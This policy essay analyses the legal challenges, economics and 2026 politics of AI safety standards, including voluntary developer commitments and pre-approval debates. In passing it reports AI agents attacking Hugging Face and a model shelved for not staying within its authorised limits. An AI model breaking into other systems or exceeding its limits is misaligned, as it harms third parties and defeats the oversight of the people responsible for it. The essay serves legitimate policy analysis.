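An American developer could challenge an approval rule as a restriction on speech, as an overreach by the agency that issued it, or as unfair treatment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines all three challenges and concludes that a carefully written rule would probably survive. That conclusion suits Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours much tighter limits on AI development.

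The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts have sometimes treated software as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read and discuss, from the machine instructions that a computer runs. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that researchers write to train a model, but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that nobody reads to learn another person's ideas.

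A model's output is harder to separate from speech. Someone who uses a model to write a political leaflet is expressing an opinion, and the Supreme Court has held that readers also have free-speech rights. A developer could argue that blocking its model restricts its customers' speech.

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher write that the government could justify an outright ban on publishing research only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They expect courts to treat approval of AI models instead as a licensing procedure with proper safeguards, and to allow it.

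In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, and must either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. If courts treated a model as speech, a refusal default with no time limit would be hard to defend. Anthropic's draft, in which Commerce has to make its case to a judge, would be easier to defend. The refusal default may therefore be the design most open to legal challenge, even though it best protects complying developers from a rival's untested model.

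Developers could bring a second challenge, arguing that the rule's maker lacked the authority to make it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it settles a matter of great economic and political importance. If a president tried to build a permanent approval system out of old export control laws, developers would have a strong argument that Congress had not clearly authorised it. Mark and Scher therefore think Congress would have to pass a new law.

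Even with such a law, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. Mark and Scher consider this delay the largest obstacle to approval rules, more serious than the First Amendment. If revising a test takes a year, developers could release several generations of models under a test designed for older models. Congress could give the agency a faster procedure, but developers would then have less chance to point out mistakes before a rule took effect.

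A claim of unfair treatment would depend on what the developer was entitled to by law. If a statute guaranteed a licence to any model that passed specified tests, the government could not withhold one without a fair procedure. Mark and Scher consider the risk small, but advise lawmakers to state exactly when a developer acquires a right to release its model. Developers also need to know this before they spend months on safety work, because they have less reason to take the tests if a regulator can refuse a model that has passed them all.

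## What happens when standards are voluntary

A developer that declines a voluntary standard can still sell its system, so the exclusion probability (e) is zero. In the worked example, exposure stays at 6, and a developer that breaks its promise while its rival complies gets 7 instead of 6. Such a standard can still last if a breach harms the developer in some other way. When the game is repeated, developers comply because a rival that notices a breach will stop complying too. For AI, whether this works depends on how developers plan to respond to a careless rival, and on whether anyone can see which promises they keep.

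### What developers have written about their rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High level, and during development as well for models that reach the Critical level.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause itself is slightly broader, because it can apply once a rival develops such a system, even before release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then relax its safeguards only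 if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI had said it would release no model above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule rated models after safeguards were in place.

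Suppose OpenAI tests a model for three months and a rival tests a similar one for one month. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could cut its own testing to five weeks and still be the more careful of the two, while recovering most of the sales it would have lost by waiting. But the least careful developer would set the level of care for everyone with such a clause, even if it had never made a promise itself.

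The clause still appears to be in force. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, and the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page up to 9 November include no replacement.

OpenAI can't use the clause to escape the law. It has a separate policy for complying with the EU's AI Act, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes further than the law requires. A careless rival gives OpenAI a reason to relax only the measures that go beyond its legal duties.

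Other developers have written similar clauses. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

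### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

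Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

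Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy replaces the promise to pause with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of the company's models.

This reasoning is convenient for a company that earns more by continuing. It may also be correct, since a pause by one developer does not remove the danger if another builds the same system a few months later. Either way, the old promise was weakest in a close race, which is the situation it was meant for. A developer far ahead of its rivals would lose little by pausing, but the closer the race, the more it would lose and the stronger its reason to rewrite the promise before it has to pause.

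Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, makes a broader accusation in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The group writes that all three have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, with no outside rule to stop them.

### How well companies keep their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) turned these into a detailed scoring scheme and graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average score was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero.

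A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may have excellent security and say nothing about it, partly because the details would help thieves. In the repeated game, this silence matters almost as much as a breach would, because rivals cannot respond to what they cannot see. Under the earlier condition, w ≥ 1/(1 + 4m), a developer whose rivals never notice a breach (m = 0) has no reason to keep the promise unless it values its next release at least as much as its current one.

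At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. In a second study, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compared those twelve policies with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The policies scored between 8 and 35 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only 52 percent.

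The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on their policies and conduct. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D−.

These scores depend on the judgment of whoever chose the criteria, and standards from nuclear power may suit AI poorly. None of the three studies measures what the companies would have done without their promises. All three found that companies differ widely, so a developer that keeps its promises can expect to compete with some that don't.

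### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress. For years no outsider verified it, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

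In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined which companies joined the programme and whether members then reduced their toxic emissions faster than non-members. They used the US government's public register of toxic emissions to follow roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

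The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, tended to pollute more than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members and, on some estimates, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had attracted companies that wanted its reputation without doing the work, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

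Their study could not establish whether membership caused the slower improvement, because companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar ones outside the programme. They found that taking part raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. In a companion study, however, they found that the programme had reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds.

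Members may have treated accidents and pollution differently because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while steady emissions mostly harm neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary standards should work best against failures that embarrass or endanger the developer. They would do less to prevent harm to outsiders who can't trace it to a company.

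### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, has a much better reputation. Teams of INPO engineers and staff from other utilities visit each plant roughly every two years and rate it. The heads of the other utilities see the ratings, though the public does not, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

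Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own standards body, was not responsible for all of the improvement, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

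Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought INPO depended heavily on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the utility's board a blunt assessment of its executives, and the most senior ones soon left. A utility that ignored INPO risked losing its permission to operate, because poor practice would eventually lead the NRC to intervene.

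Most nuclear utilities had a regional monopoly, so a plant that spent more on training did not lose customers to one that spent less. State regulators often let them pass the cost on to households. AI developers compete for the same customers and have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind them, so they lack the two conditions that most helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They do share the fear that brought the utilities together, that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them.

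### The executive order of June 2026

For most of 2026, the United States tried to set up something like a safety review for AI without passing a law. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement alarmed officials in an administration that had until then opposed most AI regulation.

The White House planned a signing ceremony for an executive order on 21 May, with technology executives present. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days to examine advanced models before release. President Trump cancelled the event, telling reporters he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, had joined industry figures in lobbying against the draft.

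Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency would decide which models had advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government would help choose these partners. The order does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and it does not require developers to fix any problems the government finds.

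The section also states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* noted that binding rules would have to come from Congress. According to The Next Web, companies could decline to take part without penalty.

Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also expected the order to cover only large jumps in cyber capability, not every new version of a model. If he was right, a developer that took part would lose little to a rival that declined. The order kept this disadvantage small by involving very few commitments, which also limited how much it could improve safety.

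### Two interventions in June

Ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce issued the export control directive that took Anthropic's Fable off the market until 30 June. The directive also covered the company's Mythos models.

Export control law is meant to prevent foreign access to sensitive goods and technology, and it can also apply to foreigners inside the United States. This may explain why export controls ended access for everyone, since an online service would struggle to check each user's nationality.

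The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the action starkly contradicts the executive order's ban on licensing. The criticism has some merit as a matter of policy, but legally the ban covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and another section preserves the powers that departments already have by law. The order does not address whether export control law allows the government to withdraw a commercial model from the American public.

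On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone but began "with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this bad news and said the company was working with the government towards general release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

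Unlike the action against Anthropic, this was a request. OpenAI cited no order or statute, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, though nobody outside the company knows what OpenAI would have done without that example. OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with a large customer.

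### The unpublished framework

In early July, the government was negotiating release standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 29 July, close to the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary.

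Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. A White House official told CBS News that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News later released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

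It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed its cars to pass a predictable emissions test. But if the procedure is also secret, developers don't know what the government expects, what happens when a model falls short or how to appeal, so they can't tell what they would gain by complying. They also can't tell whether a rival has complied, so the framework does little to build trust between them.

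### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

Developers made further promises. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. They are to assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, as well as the company's safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's rules for the assessments also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication.

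Evaluators inside a company are far more likely than outsiders to notice that it has cut its testing short. In the repeated game, raising the chance of noticing a breach from one in ten to one in two reduces the minimum weight a developer must give its next release to have reason to comply from 0.71 to 0.33. But the evaluators cannot stop a release, and a developer can avoid this scrutiny by never inviting them in.

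The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. CNA reports that on 3 December, officials and the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines for it. Besides hiring an external auditor, each company is to form an internal team by the end of the year and announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

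The accord resembles Responsible Care in its early years. Each company writes its own internal standards, and no penalty has been announced for missing a deadline. The outside auditors are an improvement, although each company hires its own.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they asked for or promised | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump | Government access to some models for up to 30 days | None on developers |
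| 12 June | Department of Commerce | Restriction of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Binding export controls |
| 26 June | US government | A limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Request |
| By 1 August | White House and agencies | Participation in an unpublished review framework | Officially voluntary |
| 12 September | Anthropic, followed by OpenAI | Outside evaluators inside the company | Companies' promises |
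| 29 September | White House and six companies | Internal controls, external auditors and board review | Voluntary accord |

Developers have also proposed limits on one another. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports to make collective action easier. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers compare perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They would agree not to pass certain levels until they had better ways to monitor their models.

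A shared metric could make it easier to see when a developer breaches the limits. Pachocki acknowledges, however, that developers test on different data and that a model can become more capable without its perplexity changing. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step and admitted that competitors can use them to see where it stands. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers are less careful when they know where their competitors stand, so publishing the figures would help only if other developers also accepted the limits. No other developer had publicly done so when the proposal appeared.

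### Whether case-by-case intervention protects careful developers

The June interventions showed that the government could keep a leading model away from most customers. In principle, this power protects developers that comply from competition with rivals whose models are blocked, though the benefit depends on whether the government blocks the right models.

Suppose it intervenes according to how capable a model looks, and is equally likely to stop a careful developer's model and a careless one's. Let that chance be 50 percent, and let a stopped developer get −1, as before. If its rival complies, a developer then gets 2.5 from complying and 3 from not complying. Raising the chance of intervention doesn't solve the problem. The general condition for compliance is

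6 − 7g ≥ 7 − 8g, which means g ≥ 1

where g is the chance that the government stops any given model. Complying is never the better choice unless the government stops every model, in which case nothing reaches the market.

In this example, exposure falls from 6 to 1.5 mainly because complying has become less valuable, so the fall is a misleading guide to how well the public is protected. If the same 50 percent chance applied only to careless developers, exposure would be 3 and complying would be worth 6 against 3.

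The real interventions were somewhat better targeted than this. The government acted on a known weakness in Fable's safeguards, and a developer with stronger safeguards might have avoided the controls. But there was no published standard that Anthropic could have met in advance to be sure of avoiding them.

Case-by-case decisions also make it easier to treat rivals differently. Anthropic was already fighting the Department of Defense in court over the department's attempt to label it a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. Before the June interventions, Senator Mark Warner warned that officials might use the testing programme to press companies to make partisan changes to their products.

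The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether politics influenced the government's treatment of AI developers. The government reacted much more strongly to Fable than to GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. But it then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and both companies were free to proceed again within three weeks. Two cases with different facts cannot settle the question, but the suspicion of political bias may be enough to change developers' incentives. A company that thinks officials will stop its models because they dislike it, or approve them because they like it, has more reason to spend money on lobbying than on safety tests.

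Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), identifies two weaknesses in the framework that could add to this suspicion. The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models have crossed it, and no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners, who get a head start with the newest models. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, carry out the assessments, and that a standards agency publish the criteria for partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, so her proposals would make favouritism easier to spot without making the review a condition of release.

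### Developers that held back anyway

Several developers delayed models in 2026 without a government forcing them to, so exposure alone does not explain their decisions. Anthropic limited Mythos in April before any official had restricted it, and in November it postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

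OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the pause, and estimates that new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. In the autumn, OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

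The Preparedness Framework probably had some effect. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, which gave employees and critics a written promise to cite. But OpenAI let Astra work continue if it met the company's new security requirements, and only OpenAI judged whether those requirements were good enough.

A developer may hold back because its own mistakes would harm it. OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and another incident could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. These losses have the same effect as the expected fine in the worked example. Once they average 2, complying is at least as good as not complying, whatever the rival does, even though the developer's exposure to a careless rival is still 6.

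Voluntary standards only work for harm that has consequences for the developer. Chemical companies in the voluntary Responsible Care program, for example, seem to have cut accidents at their own plants but not pollution. An AI developer has good reason to stop its agents from breaking into another company, since investigators can trace them. It has less reason to prevent harm that is spread among many people or that nobody can trace to one model.

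The delays may also have hurt the companies less than they appear to. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of the year, so neither was waiting while its main rival sped ahead. OpenAI also kept selling other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. And after June, both companies knew that the government might step in if they released something dangerous, so even a delay that no law required could partly have been a response to that possibility.

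OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is nevertheless hard to explain as a gesture that sacrificed little. According to a Reuters report in September, OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI withheld its newest flagship while a competitor's model, Claude Opus 5.5, led the Artificial Analysis index.

These cases show that some developers will accept a delay of weeks or months after a specific warning. They are weaker evidence of how developers handle routine safety work, when there is no alarming result to explain to investors and no incident in the news. Developers also have good reason to announce a delay but not to disclose that they cut a test from three weeks to one, so the public record of 2026 probably makes voluntary restraint look more common than it was.

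## Who gains and who pays under a mandatory standard

A legislature can repeal a safety standard, and officials who dislike it can underfund the regulator. A mandatory standard therefore lasts only while enough companies, voters and officials want to keep it. Some AI developers have asked for one, perhaps because it would make careful work affordable for them or because smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

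### Why a developer may want a binding rule

A developer in the worked example gets 2 if nobody complies and 6 if both developers do. It therefore has a reason to lobby for a law that binds both, even though the law would end its freedom to cheat. Companies have a similar reason to welcome regulation in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

A company can sincerely ask for a rule while doing less safety work than the rule would require, because the work may cost too much unless its rivals have to do it too.

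OpenAI's statements are consistent with this. Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI systems that speed up AI development require "more than voluntary commitments". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the requirements would apply to both OpenAI and its competitors. But a company that wanted to burden its competitors would ask for the same thing in much the same words.

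### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, describe how a dominant company can profit by raising its competitors' costs. A dominant company that cuts prices to drive out a rival loses money at first, and loses it faster than the rival does. Raising the rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

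In their model, a dominant company competes with many small ones. When a rule raises the small companies' costs, they sell less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose it has 60 percent of sales, and a 1 percent rise in price makes customers buy 1 percent less and small companies supply 2 percent more. A rule that adds 9 to the small companies' cost of producing one more unit would then raise the price by 4, if the dominant company kept its output the same. The dominant company would gain if the rule added less than 4 to its own average cost.

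Safety testing is mostly a fixed cost, because testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that Salop and Scheffman modelled costs that vary with output. A fixed cost does harm mainly by keeping companies out of the market.

Suppose the tests for a new model cost $20 million. A large developer earns $2 billion a year if an entrant joins the market and $2.1 billion if it doesn't. The entrant expects to earn $15 million before paying for the tests.

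| Profit, $ million | No rule | Everyone pays for tests | Entrant is exempt | Government pays for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 2,000 | 2,080 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Entrant | 15 | 0 (stays out) | 15 | 15 |

The tests cost the large developer 1 percent of its profit, but they cost the entrant a third more than it hoped to earn. If every developer has to pay for the tests, the large developer ends up $80 million better off because the rule removes a competitor.

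The table leaves out any gain from stopping careless rivals. If the rule also saved the large developer $100 million in sales that it would otherwise lose to a careless company of its own size, the developer would favour the rule in all three versions. Lawmakers can therefore test a developer's motive by seeing whether it still supports a rule after they exempt small companies or pay for the tests. The developer should accept either change if it wants protection from careless rivals, but resist both if it wants to keep entrants out.

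Investors' reactions to news that a strict law has become more likely could provide more evidence. A small developer that already does careful work should gain value if the law mainly protects careful companies, and lose value if it mainly burdens small ones. After the law takes effect, researchers could check whether fewer companies enter the market and whether customers pay more for models of the same quality. Nobody has published such a study for AI.

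OpenAI's June plan gives mixed evidence about the company's motives. It would limit mandatory testing to the most capable models and require yearly audits only of large frontier developers. It also calls for public funding of the federal testing centre, CAISI, and for grants to organisations that assess AI. These are not obvious choices for a company trying to burden startups. But a developer that feared careless rivals should also want a regulator that can stop their releases, and the plan would deny CAISI that power.

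The plan would, however, keep some competitors out of the federal market, because agencies could not use frontier systems on government devices unless the systems had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the United States. It attributes OpenAI's position to both business interest and genuine concern about safety.

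Developers may also support a federal law because it would override state ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the best federal framework yet proposed. But he thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws. A developer could favour such a bill without caring about careless rivals or small ones.

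### Why the safest developer may lose money

A standard can also hurt the company that already exceeds it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) analyses an industry in which companies choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. Without a standard, they choose different levels of quality to avoid competing for the same customers. A minimum standard forces the company with the lower-quality product to improve it. The other company then improves its product to stay ahead, but the gap still narrows and price competition increases.

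Suppose two companies sell products of quality H and L, and serving an extra customer costs nothing. Customers value each unit of quality at somewhere between 0 and 1, spread evenly. If both companies set their best price, the better one charges

2H(H − L) / (4H − L)

and the worse one charges L(H − L) / (4H − L). The table shows what happens when a standard raises L from 2 to 3 while H stays at 10.

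| | No standard | Standard of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Better company's price | 4.21 | 3.78 |
| Worse company's price | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Better company's revenue per potential customer | 2.22 | 2.05 |

The better company's product was more than three times as good as the standard required, yet its revenue falls by about 8 percent. It could recover a little of that revenue by raising its quality, but that costs money. Customers gain, because they pay less for each unit of quality from either company and more of them buy.

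Who gains from a mandatory standard depends on how companies compete, according to later research reviewed in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009). When companies compete on price, the standard tends to help the company with the lower-quality product, because it commits that company to a quality it could not credibly have promised. When they compete on how much to produce, both companies lose profit.

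A developer whose reputation for safety attracts banks and hospitals might therefore prefer its rivals to stay less safe. If it asks for a strict standard anyway, that is some evidence that it has a motive other than profiting from weaker competition. The evidence is limited because the model assumes customers can see quality. Where they cannot, a standard that makes safety visible might raise the careful developer's sales.

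### What drug approval cost

The best-known attempt to measure the public's losses from pre-market approval concerns American medicines. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it as unsafe within, at most, 180 days. That year, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked as well, put clinical trials under the FDA's supervision and removed the time limit. In effect, companies now had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

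Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To see whether the fall would have happened anyway, he fitted a model to the earlier years using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than companies introduced.

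Having fewer new drugs might still have been good for patients if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that buyers would abandon an ineffective drug after some experience with it, so he compared demand for new drugs one year and four years after launch. Demand for drugs launched in the early 1960s had hardly fallen. From this he estimated that a year's new drugs had brought patients benefits of about $43 million in their first year, and that patients had wasted only $0.4 million on ineffective ones. He put the net loss from the amendments at $330 million to $400 million a year, roughly equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

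Peltzman also compared hospitals, whose expert committees often choose which drugs to stock, with other buyers. Before the amendments, new drugs took 14 percent of sales outside hospitals within a year of launch, but less than 6 percent of sales to hospitals. Afterwards, both figures were just under 5 percent. The earlier gap arose mostly because hospitals were slower to buy new drugs, not because their experts refused bad drugs that the law later removed. After four years, the pre-amendment drugs' share of hospital sales had doubled to almost 12 percent, while their share elsewhere had barely changed.

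Peltzman's estimate of the waste is probably much too low, because steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works. Patients often recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and believe that it works. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market before the amendments and eventually judged about 1,050 of them ineffective.

The fall in new drugs also had other causes. Economists who compared the American and British industries found that research had become less productive in both, though the decline was steeper in the United States. Peltzman left the amendments' effects on drug safety to a longer study, so the figures in his article exclude any deaths or injuries that the new rules prevented.

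The costs did not fall equally on all companies. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, and that regulation was a major reason drug development had become more expensive and risky. This is what we would expect from the example of the entrant, although large companies might have increased their share of innovation even without the new rules.

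Later research supports faster reviews, with some reservations. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker approvals funded by industry fees saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that later proved unsafe took no more than about 56,000. That year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper, found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020.

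### Late approval and wrongful approval

A regulator can make the mistake of letting a dangerous product onto the market or of keeping a good one off it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. The article cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

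Officials have more reason to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid delaying a useful one. Reporters can photograph people injured by an approved drug, but the families of patients who died waiting for a drug may never learn that it existed. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another test, even when the delay is likely to lead to more deaths than the test prevents.

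Suppose a new AI model would bring its users benefits worth 10 a month more than the model it replaces. There is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous, and a test would catch 80 percent of dangerous models. If the test takes three months, the expected loss from delaying a safe model is 28.5 (0.95 × 10 × 3). The test lowers the chance of a disaster by 4 percentage points, so it is worth doing if a disaster would cause harm worth more than about 710. If an equally accurate test takes one month, that threshold falls to about 240.

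Drug research shows that delay can do great harm, but not whether delaying AI systems would do more harm than testing them would prevent. Dangerous drugs mostly harm the people who take them, whereas an AI system that helps someone attack a power grid harms people who never used it. Delay may also do less harm in AI, because most customers can keep using an older model for a few more weeks, while a patient may have no other treatment.

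### The 2026 dispute over pre-approval

In Washington, the two sides disagree less about testing than about what should follow it. Castro argues against a system of government permission in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. But like Sexton, who argues for mandatory vetting, he wants Congress to give CAISI more money for testing models. Castro adds that the major developers have generally not objected to government access for evaluation. He would keep testing cooperative. OpenAI would make it mandatory but let the developer decide whether to release the model, while Sexton would keep a model that failed its review off the market.

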